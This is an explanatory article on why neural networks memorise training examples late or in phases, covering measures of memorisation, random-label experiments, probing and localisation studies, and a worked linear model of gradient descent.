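# Why neural networks memorise late or in phases, and how to test the explanations

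## What does it mean for a network to memorise late or in phases?

Memorisation means fitting a training example in a way that depends on that example having been in the training set. Generalisation means performing correctly on examples that were not in the training set. Most trained neural networks do both, but they may start doing so at different times. In many runs, the network first learns what the examples of a class have in common and only later fits the exceptions, such as a photograph of a frog labelled "truck". In other runs, the network fits its whole training set early and generalises long afterwards, which researchers call grokking. Either change may be gradual, or it may happen within a small part of the run, with long periods of little change before and after.

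### How training works

A network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten classes. What it computes depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples lie from the answers supplied with them. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

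$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set; with 50,000 images and batches of 100, it takes 500 steps. Many training setups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so works against solutions that need large weights.

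Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the same share on examples kept out of training. Researchers follow a run over time by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular steps, and examining them afterwards. They may also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen piece of information from the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes before its output). For instance, they can use a probe to test whether the true class of the frog is still readable inside a network that outputs "truck".

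### Three measures of memorisation

*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that "memorisation" has no widely adopted definition and that many papers use it as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". This matters for questions of timing because a network can fit an ordinary example by generalising, so early fitting is not evidence of early memorising.

One remedy is to deliberately give some training examples wrong labels. If a frog is labelled "truck" and the network outputs "truck", it cannot have learned that answer from the other frogs, which are all labelled "frog". Accuracy on the altered examples, scored against the altered labels, therefore measures memorisation. Plotting this accuracy across checkpoints also shows the memorisation onset, the step at which the network begins to output the memorised answers. The method needs only one training run, but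 it doesn't show whether the network has also memorised any of the unaltered examples.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score that applies to every example. Train the network many times with the example in the training set and many times with it left out, and compare how often the network gives that example's label:

$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{gives the label} \mid \text{trained with it}] - \Pr[\text{gives the label} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

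Suppose networks trained with an odd photograph of a penguin classify it as a bird 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time. The score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. For a typical photograph of a sparrow, the two figures might be 99% and 97%. The networks fit the sparrow better than the penguin, but its score is only 0.02 because they can learn to classify it correctly from the other bird photographs.

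Leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn, often enough to average away chance, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer runs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the images. Each image was therefore missing from about 600 networks, so they could score every image from the same set of runs. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more, and the high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical pictures, outliers and labelling errors. Networks evidently memorise a fair amount even when nobody has tampered with the labels.

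For language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the usual measure is verbatim extraction. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompt a model with the words that preceded a string in the training data and have it always choose the most likely next token. If the model continues with exactly that string, they call the string extractable. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In their tests, they required an exact match over 50 tokens, about 25 words.

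Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorisation because a capable model can predict them without having memorised them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from one model's training data with matched passages dated after its training cutoff. For 10-token matches, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the unseen passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, equivalent to roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions.

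Extraction and Feldman's score can give different results for the same text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied Feldman's score to text by training 400 language models, each on a random quarter of a data set. A stock-options notice that a website issues from a template, changing only the company and the prices, scored 0.036, while a news report printed in capitals scored 0.65. Leaving out one copy of a text makes little difference while near-copies remain, and among texts with near-copies the score tended to fall as their number rose (a correlation of −0.39). But Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce a text more readily the more often it occurs in the training data, so a model may reproduce the notice word for word despite its low score.

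A model can recite a passage even when its training data contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed from the training data the passages that a model had completed verbatim and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. Some had near-copies left in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having trained on that particular text. Feldman's score directly tests whether a model's output depends on having trained on the example. But tracking the score through training requires hundreds of runs at every checkpoint, so wrong labels are more convenient for studying when memorisation happens.

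### Plateaus and phase changes

A plateau is a stretch of training in which a measured quantity hardly changes. A phase change is a fast change in a measured quantity between two periods of slow change. The name recalls phase transitions in physics, such as freezing, but a phase change in training may not be a phase transition in that sense.

"Late" and "in phases" both describe the shape of a curve, which depends partly on what the experimenter plots. Suppose a language model gives the correct next token the same probability $p$ at each of the 50 positions in a passage. Sampling from the model then produces the whole passage with probability $p^{50}$. As $p$ climbs from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, that probability goes from 0.5% to 8% to 61%. A plot of exact reproduction can therefore show a sudden step even when $p$ rises gradually. Other jumps may well mark a real reorganisation inside the network,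 so a jump still needs to be explained.

### Random labels and the order of learning

The modern debate goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. Networks with far more weights than training examples were generalising well, although classical theory gave no reason to expect this of a model flexible enough to fit any set of labels. One possible explanation was that SGD could not in practice find weights that fit arbitrary labels. To test this, they replaced the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones, so that nothing in an image predicted its label. They kept the optimiser settings they had used for the true labels.

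These accuracies, in per cent, are for networks trained without weight decay or other explicit regularisation (techniques meant to limit overfitting). Inception and AlexNet are network designs for images, and the plain network has three hidden layers of 512 units.

| Network and data | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
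| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that helped with new images, yet they had fitted nearly all of the training set. They had enough capacity to do so. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples that consist of $d$ numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, $n$ = 50,000 and $d$ = 2,352, which gives 102,352 weights. Every network they trained on CIFAR10 had more than 1.2 million.

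With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then it fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks were learning the remaining regularity and also fitting the noise.

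*Understanding deep learning* thus ruled out the explanation that networks generalise because they can effectively represent only simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, if that were so, training error on random labels should have been high, but it was not. The same network and optimiser generalise on one set of labels and memorise on another, so an explanation has to take the data into account.

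Final accuracies do not show the order in which a network fits its training data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined the course of training, using two-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and small image networks on CIFAR10. In one experiment they trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When pure noise replaced the images, the examples differed about as much as they would by chance. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that the easy examples fit simple patterns, which the network reliably learns within the first epoch.

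In another experiment, researchers mixed regularity and noise in the same training set by randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels, then tracked accuracy on the training set and on held-out images. Held-out accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the network fitted the noise. Over the same period, the decision boundaries grew more complex. The researchers measured this by counting images whose predicted class flips when the pixels change by too little for a person to notice. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, reduced the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

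The order of learning seems well established for these data sets, but the wording used to describe it is more doubtful. Arpit and colleagues write that networks "prioritize learning simple patterns first", which implies a preference, while the curves show only what was learned earlier. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues give no rigorous explanation of the effect. Feldman and Zhang object that even the regularised networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels, so the experiments do not show that learning is possible without memorisation.

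### The explanations on offer

At least five explanations compete, and they differ on what happens before the memorised answers appear. The rate explanation is that memorisation is late because example-specific parts of the solution receive weaker gradients and so grow more slowly. Thousands of frog images contribute to the gradient for a feature they share, while only the mislabelled frog contributes to the gradient for its own quirk. On this account, each part of the solution has its own timescale, the number of training steps it needs, and the network never switches from one mode to another.

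Whole solutions may instead compete. A network can often lower the same loss with a general rule or with something closer to a lookup table, and whichever develops faster removes the error that would have driven the other's development. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the decade since the random-label experiments, credits the idea of this race to Saxe and Sodhani. Either solution could develop first, depending on the data and the training settings.

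Sudden steps in the loss suggest that the network was missing a component it needed. If a language model cannot use some regularity until it has a mechanism for looking back at the right earlier word, the loss may plateau while that mechanism forms and drop once it works.

If training resembles drawing weights at random until some setting fits the data, functions that more weight settings produce should tend to appear earlier. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites work by Valle Pérez and collaborators in which random weights were exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one.

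According to the fallback explanation, training looks for a rule first and memorises only when the rule fails, which implies something like intent. This fits the curves of Arpit and colleagues as well as the rate explanation does, but it also requires the rule's failure to cause the memorising, not just precede it. If the rate explanation is right, the weights that store the mislabelled frog start to grow at the beginning of training, and a sensitive enough measurement should detect this growth well before the network first answers "truck".

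## What happens inside a network when it memorises a wrong label?

Accuracy curves show when a network begins to output the wrong labels in its training set, but not whether it still computes the correct answers for those examples before outputting the wrong ones. To find out, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two tasks whose correct solutions have known steps.

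### Two tasks with known rules

In the first task, the network receives a prompt such as "3012+2473=" and has to produce the sum one digit at a time. Both numbers are between 1000 and 4999. The dataset has 40,000 sums for training and another 10,000 for validation.

The second task consists of questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The researchers invented three groups of 20 people and linked them by relations. The training data contain the separate facts, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and 6,400 questions that combine two facts. To answer by reasoning, the network must first find Drew, the "bridge entity", and then Helen. Another 1,600 questions are for validation.

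Du and colleagues then replaced 5% of the training answers with wrong ones, which made 2,000 wrong sums and 320 wrong names. Each wrong sum differs from the true sum in every position, so correct addition never produces the wrong label's digit in any position. For example, 3012+2473 is 5485, and the wrong label is 7143. The network for addition had four layers and the one for questions had eight.

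Most of their measurements concern only the first token of the answer, which is the thousands digit of a sum or the name of a person. They focused on this token because, when they supplied the correct first digit of a memorised sum, the network produced the other correct digits almost perfectly, although it had trained only on the wrong ones.

### The true answer comes first

The researchers scored the mislabelled examples twice at each checkpoint, once against the wrong label and once against the true answer. In the addition task, accuracy against the true answers was already close to 100% at step 1,000 and was about the same at step 4,000. It began to fall only after step 5,000, while accuracy against the wrong labels rose. At the batch size they used, the network had trained on each wrong label about 250 times by step 5,000. By the end of training, it gave the wrong label for nearly all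 the mislabelled examples but still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

The two-hop questions followed the same order, although accuracy against the true answers never reached 100%. In both tasks, accuracy on the mislabelled examples at first rose in step with validation accuracy. So for a long stretch of training, the network handled mislabelled sums much like sums that were not in its training data.

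Other kinds of network show this order too. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Cory Stephenson and colleagues shuffled half of the labels in sets of photographs. Their image networks first assigned many of the mislabelled photographs to their true classes. Once the networks began to fit the wrong labels, they did so quickly. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports results for plain multilayer networks with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels wrong. At epoch 5 the networks still gave the true answer for 96%, 96%, 94% and 83% of the mislabelled examples, and the wrong label for at most 3%. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12.

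Networks do not always fit correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on another kind of arithmetic, and the networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. Liu and Lu could still recover the arithmetic rule from the weights when 80% of the labels were wrong.

### Looking for the true answer after memorisation

Du and colleagues consider two hypotheses about how a trained network produces a memorised wrong label. The network may switch between two separate mechanisms, bypassing the rule for memorised examples and retrieving the stored label directly. Or it may compute the rule's answer for every example and then override it for the memorised ones. The outputs would be identical, but the activations for a memorised example would differ. The true answer should be detectable in some layer before the wrong label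 replaces it if the network overrides the rule, but undetectable throughout if the network bypasses it.

They looked for it in two ways, with the logit lens and with linear probes. Each layer of a transformer adds its output, number by number, to a list called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns that list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer and checks which token scores highest. It needs no training, unlike a linear probe, which computes only weighted sums of the activations.

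For addition, they relied on the logit lens because a trained probe could do some of the arithmetic itself. The thousands digit of a sum is the total of the two leading digits, plus one if the lower digits produce a carry, which happens in about half of cases. A probe that learned only the total for each pair of leading digits would therefore be right about half the time.

At layer 2 (counting from 0), the logit lens found the true first digit for about 50% of the memorised sums and the wrong label's digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the last, it found the true digit for about 0% and the wrong label's digit for about 100%. Choosing at random among the eight possible digits would score 12.5%, and always choosing one of the two most common would score about 22%. The true digit therefore appears well above chance at layer 2, even though the network is about to output a different one. But a layer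 that added the leading digits and ignored the carry would also score 50%, so the network may be overriding a partial sum instead of a finished one.

In the two-hop task, a linear probe at layer 5 recovered the true person for more than 30% of the memorised questions, against a chance level of 5%. The probe was tested on only 64 questions, a fifth of the 320 memorised, so the 30% is rough, but it is too far above 5% to be luck. The wrong name was readable from layer 4 onwards, whereas the correct answers to validation questions were readable from layer 2. To check whether the result held in a larger model, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, from scratch on addition. Using the logit lens, they again found the true digit in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers.

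### What a probe can show

These readings count against switching in its pure form. They do not establish that the network uses the true answer to produce the wrong one, because a probe can detect information even if later parts of the network don't use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, against a chance level of 2%, on trials where the model had output a wrong answer.

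Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts objects and found mismatches between what a probe could read and what affected the answer. They used activation patching, which copies some activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet patching those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly from the same parts, but patching them changed the answer. A weak reading is therefore poor evidence that information is absent or unimportant. The logit lens can also miss information that an early layer holds in a different format from the last layer. The tuned lens, a variant also described in *Why Linear Interpretability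 Works* (2026), adds a trained conversion for each layer.

A trained probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which tag each word has.

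A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second did almost as well on the control's meaningless tags as on the real task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

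*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that a control score reflects the probe alone. Its own method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. A control also has to account for the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies steps in a chain of reasoning, where earlier steps succeed more often than later ones. One of its controls therefore shuffles labels only among steps at the same position, so that knowing the position helps the probe equally on real and shuffled labels. For the addition task, a matching control would assign a random answer to each pair of leading digits and test whether a probe could learn these answers.

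Another control repeats the probing on an untrained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied this control to a network that generates molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the same architecture with random weights, so its score was not evidence of anything the network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar false positive, in which a probe detected the sentiment of film reviews in a language model with random weights. It recommends comparing against both random-weight networks and partly trained checkpoints. Partly trained checkpoints are especially useful for studying memorisation, because a checkpoint from before memorisation begins has already learned the rule and lacks only the wrong labels.

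Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that training put the information in the network. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects whether a language model treats a statement as true, and split the model's activations into thousands of separate features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that ranked high on both measures reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features chosen by alignment with the probe alone and 1% for random features.

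When removing part of a network changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. *Dead Salmons* notes that a network often has several pathways that can each produce the same output, so one may compensate for the loss of another.

### Interfering with the rule

Du and colleagues did intervene, and their clearest experiment concerns the bridge entity. Suppose the network has memorised a wrong answer to the question about Adam. It could in principle go straight from the wording of the question to that answer, without working out that Adam's mentor is Drew.

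To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify the bridge entity from the activations at one layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated the process until a new probe scored below 10%. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations. For comparison, they deleted a random direction or the average bridge-entity direction instead. Deleting the bridge entity substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answers, most of all at layer 2, and lowered the probability of correct answers to validation questions even more. The memorised answers therefore depend partly on an intermediate result needed only to apply the rule.

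The other experiments measure how much a component contributes to an answer by a quantity called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average logit of the answer in question. The researchers measure it in a normal run (clean), a run on a different example (corrupt), and a normal run with part of the activations replaced (patched). The formula gives a value near 1 if the replaced part hardly mattered and near 0 if the answer depended on it.

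Du and colleagues used a fast approximation to patching to estimate which connections matter for memorised answers and which for rule-based ones. They call each set a circuit. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the rule's circuit was often a subset of the memorisation circuit. They take this as a sign that memorisation builds on the rule. The inference is weaker in the addition task, because the memorisation circuit there includes a very large share of all the connections, and a circuit that size would contain most others.

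They also disabled attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the two-hop task, disabling the heads that pick up the person and the two relations severely damaged rule-based answers and did milder damage to memorised ones. In the addition task, the heads that pick up the thousands digits mattered most for the rule. Disabling the heads for the hundreds digits barely affected the rule but harmed memorisation about as much as disabling the thousands-digit heads did. Du and colleagues conclude that a memorised label depends a little on many parts of the input, rather than on a lookup that fails when one part of the key is missing. That makes sense for addition, because the leading digits nearly determine the first digit of a sum but cannot identify one sum among 40,000.

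Finally, they compared individual neurons before and after memorisation. One mislabelled example was 3536+4028=6108 (the true sum is 7564). At step 1,000, the neuron with the most influence on this example responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It still did at the end of training, but its activation for this one sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They found the same pattern in other examples. When they restored the step-1,000 activations in the higher layers of the finished network, memorisation largely disappeared and validation performance hardly changed.

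This evidence suggests that a network memorises a wrong sum by adding a small exception to neurons that still help compute the rule. This is close to overriding, though the network may never compute a complete correct answer and then discard it. If training turned to memorising because the rule had failed, as the fallback explanation holds, one might expect the network to stop applying the rule to the memorised examples, but it continues to apply it. The experiments do not explain why the exceptions appear only after step 5,000.

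The findings come from very small networks trained on data with few wrong labels. Du and colleagues obtained similar results with 2%, 5% and 10% of the labels wrong, but they expect generalisation to collapse as that share grows. They trained every network from scratch, and almost all of the internal evidence concerns a single token. A large pretrained model may store a long wrong answer differently.

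### Whether memorisation has a location

Before this work, researchers had mostly asked where in a network memorisation happens, and many thought it was in the last few layers. Stephenson and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for that view. They measured how well each layer's activations separated the classes of photographs. After the network had memorised the wrong labels, its early layers still grouped the mislabelled photographs by their true classes, while the late layers grouped them by the wrong labels.

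They then tried to undo the memorisation by resetting one layer's weights in a network trained for 1,000 epochs to their values at an earlier epoch, leaving the other layers unchanged. Resetting only the last convolutional layer, which sits just before the three final layers, brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of the best the network had reached during training.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They trained three kinds of image network with 10% of the labels wrong. They also rewound single layers, but they measured how many of the wrong labels the network still gave. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on that number, even when they went back to an epoch when the network had fitted fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels.

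In a stricter test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the rest, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all of the wrong labels, even though the reset layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels do not return, however, that does not show that the reset layer had stored them, because retraining may have led the layer to a different solution, as Maini and colleagues point out.

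The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Rewinding a layer can break the memorised answers because they pass through it, even if earlier layers do much of the computation. In the override that Du and colleagues observed, for example, the wrong digit appears in the last layer but depends on information that earlier layers gather.

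Maini and colleagues found a kind of localisation at the level of neurons. They switched off an example's most important neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed. This required switching off an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled example, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases the neurons were spread across many layers.

They also devised a way to choose the neurons in advance, called example-tied dropout. Some neurons are always active, and each training example has a few more that are active only when that example is in the batch. After training, they switched off all the example-specific neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after.

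| Data | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the network began to misclassify were ambiguous or unusual, the kind that Feldman and Zhang found networks memorise. The result shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but ordinary training may well distribute it differently.

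In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) found a similar pattern in language models. They trained four pretrained 12-layer models on 12 text-classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong, then replaced layers of each model with the corresponding layers of a copy trained on the correct labels. Replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to replace seven to ten layers to undo all of it. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, because the activations for a mislabelled text drift towards the wrong class from the first layers onwards, and by the upper layers it is often too late to reverse the drift. However, the better a model generalised on a task, the more its deeper layers contributed to memorisation.

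Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models they had forced to memorise in two known layers. Swapping and retraining layers identified the correct layers almost every time. Probing ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, so claims about location based on probes alone are somewhat doubtful.

Later work has found little support for the idea that memorisation happens in a single location. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that studies of verbatim recall in language models disagree about whether it happens in early or late layers. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that very different activation patterns in an image generator can produce the same memorised picture.

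Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied directions, meaning combinations of many weights that change together. They ranked directions by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends, on average over many examples, when the weights move that way. A direction used for one memorised example has little effect on the loss for the others, so its average curvature is low. In an image transformer trained with 10% wrong labels, the highest-curvature directions in the last layer responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorised ones. Removing low-curvature directions from language models sharply reduced how much training text they recited. It also made them worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but left their logical reasoning largely intact.

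Wrong labels may make memorisation look easier to separate from a network's general ability than it usually is. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained language models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In one version the repeated texts were ordinary stories, and in another they also contained strings of random tokens, which, like wrong labels, follow no pattern. The researchers then tried to delete the neurons responsible for the memorisation. They could remove the random strings with little harm to the model's general ability, but removing the ordinary stories did more damage. They also proved, in a simplified model, that gradient descent does not find a solution that keeps such memories separate, even when one exists, because it reuses features that already serve generalisation.

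## Why does gradient descent fit shared patterns before single examples?

In Du and colleagues' addition task, the wrong labels were in the training set from the first step, but the network began to output them only after step 5,000. The rate explanation accounts for such a delay without assuming that training works differently at different stages. A linear model small enough to solve by hand shows how.

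### A model with one shared direction

Take $n$ training examples, each from class +1 or class −1. Example $i$ has the form

$$x_i = a\,s_i u + b\,e_i$$

where $s_i$ is its true class. All the examples share the direction $u$, while $e_i$ belongs to example $i$ alone. In a set of photographs, $u$ might stand for the features that separate frogs from trucks, and $e_i$ for the arrangement of leaves behind one particular frog. These directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and $a$ and $b$ set their strengths. The label $y_i$ equals $s_i$ unless someone has flipped it.

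The model outputs $w \cdot x_i$, and the sign of the output is its answer. It starts from $w = 0$ and follows gradient descent on the averaged squared loss

$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2$$

in steps small enough to treat time as continuous, so $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let $p$ be the weight on $u$, $q_i$ the weight on $e_i$, and $r_i = y_i - w\cdot x_i$ the error on example $i$. Then

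$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{a}{n}\sum_i s_i r_i, \qquad \frac{dq_i}{dt} = \frac{b}{n}\,r_i$$

Every example contributes to the growth of $p$, but only example $i$ contributes to the growth of $q_i$. To solve the equations, multiply each error by the true class, $z_i = s_i r_i$, and write $\bar z$ for the average over all examples. The equations separate into two exponential decays:

$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt} = -\left(a^2 + \frac{b^2}{n}\right)\bar z, \qquad \frac{d(z_i-\bar z)}{dt} = -\frac{b^2}{n}\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

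The error shared by the examples decays at rate $a^2 + b^2/n$. The difference between one example's error and the average error decays at rate $b^2/n$, which is far slower when $n$ is large.

Now set $a = b = 1$ and $n$ = 1,000, and flip 50 of the labels (5%). The average $\bar z$ starts at 0.9, and the outputs, multiplied by the true class, are

$$\text{correct label: } 1 - 0.9e^{-1.001t} - 0.1e^{-0.001t}$$

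$$\text{flipped label: } -1 - 0.9e^{-1.001t} + 1.9e^{-0.001t}$$

A positive value means the model predicts the true class. The private part is what $q_i$ contributes to the output for a flipped example.

| Time $t$ | Output, correct label | Output, flipped label | Private part, flipped label | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.001 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 95% |
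| 100 | 0.91 | 0.72 | −0.18 | 95% |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.41 | −0.49 | 95% |
| 642 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 95% → 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | −0.30 | −1.20 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | −0.91 | −1.80 | 100% |

Within a few time units, the model predicts the true class for every example, flipped or not, with an output near 0.9. Its predictions for the flipped examples switch to the wrong labels when $1.9e^{-t/1000} = 1$, at $t = 1{,}000 \ln 1.9 \approx 642$. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is step 6,420.

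Training accuracy stays at 95% for hundreds of time units and then jumps to 100%, because all 50 flipped examples cross zero together. The weights don't change abruptly at that moment. As the rate explanation predicts, the private part grows smoothly from $t = 0$ and has reached 47% of its final size by the crossing.

A new example has a private direction that was not in the training set, so the model's output for it is about 0.9 times its true class both before and after memorisation, and accuracy on new examples stays at 100%. The shared weight $p$ doesn't change either. The model outputs a wrong label for a memorised training example only because the private part outweighs the shared one. Du and colleagues found similar overriding in their transformers.

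The simultaneous jump depends on every example having the same $b$. If $b$ varies between examples, with the same distribution for flipped and correct labels, each flipped example crosses at about $642/b^2$, so the examples with the strongest peculiarities cross first. With $b$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the crossings fall between $t$ = 530 and $t$ = 792, which would still look fairly sudden on a plot of the whole run. With $b$ between 0.5 and 2, they spread from $t$ = 160 to $t$ = 2,567, and training accuracy climbs gradually.

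More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, memorisation begins at about $(n/b^2)\ln(2-2\varepsilon)$. The delay grows in proportion to the number of training examples, which researchers have since tested on diffusion models. The delay shrinks as more labels are flipped, because the shared output, $1-2\varepsilon$, is then smaller and easier to outweigh. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the labels are random, $\bar z$ starts at zero, and $p$ never changes. The model then fits everything at the slow rate, which agrees with the slower start that Zhang and colleagues saw with random labels.

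The fallback explanation is therefore only partly right, because the rule's failure on an example speeds up the memorisation of that example but does not start it. At $t = 0$, the private weights of flipped and correctly labelled examples grow equally fast. Once the model has learned the shared direction, the error is 0.1 on a correct label and 1.9 on a flipped one. The flipped example's private weight then grows 19 times as fast as a correctly labelled example's, and 1.9 times as fast as it did at the start. The rule also delays the wrong answer, since the private part first has to exceed the 0.9 that the shared part contributes. If $a$ were zero, the model would give all the wrong labels, weakly, from the first step.

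### Gradients that add up

Real networks have no labelled directions $u$ and $e_i$, so a general version of the argument must start from the gradients. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that similar examples produce similar gradients, which reinforce each other when training sums them, while the parts specific to each example do not. If $m$ examples have gradients of equal length $g$, the squared length of their sum is $m^2g^2$ when the gradients are identical and $mg^2$ when they are perpendicular to each other. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss in proportion to that squared length.

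Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer and randomly permuting between 25% and 100% of the labels. As predicted, the network learned the unaltered examples faster than the altered ones. Gradients recorded from 400 examples showed that, with 25% and 50% noise, the unaltered examples accounted for more of the fall in loss at first and the altered ones for more of it later. This crossover did not appear with 75% noise. Chatterjee also compared the average contribution per example over the first ten steps, and described the results as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

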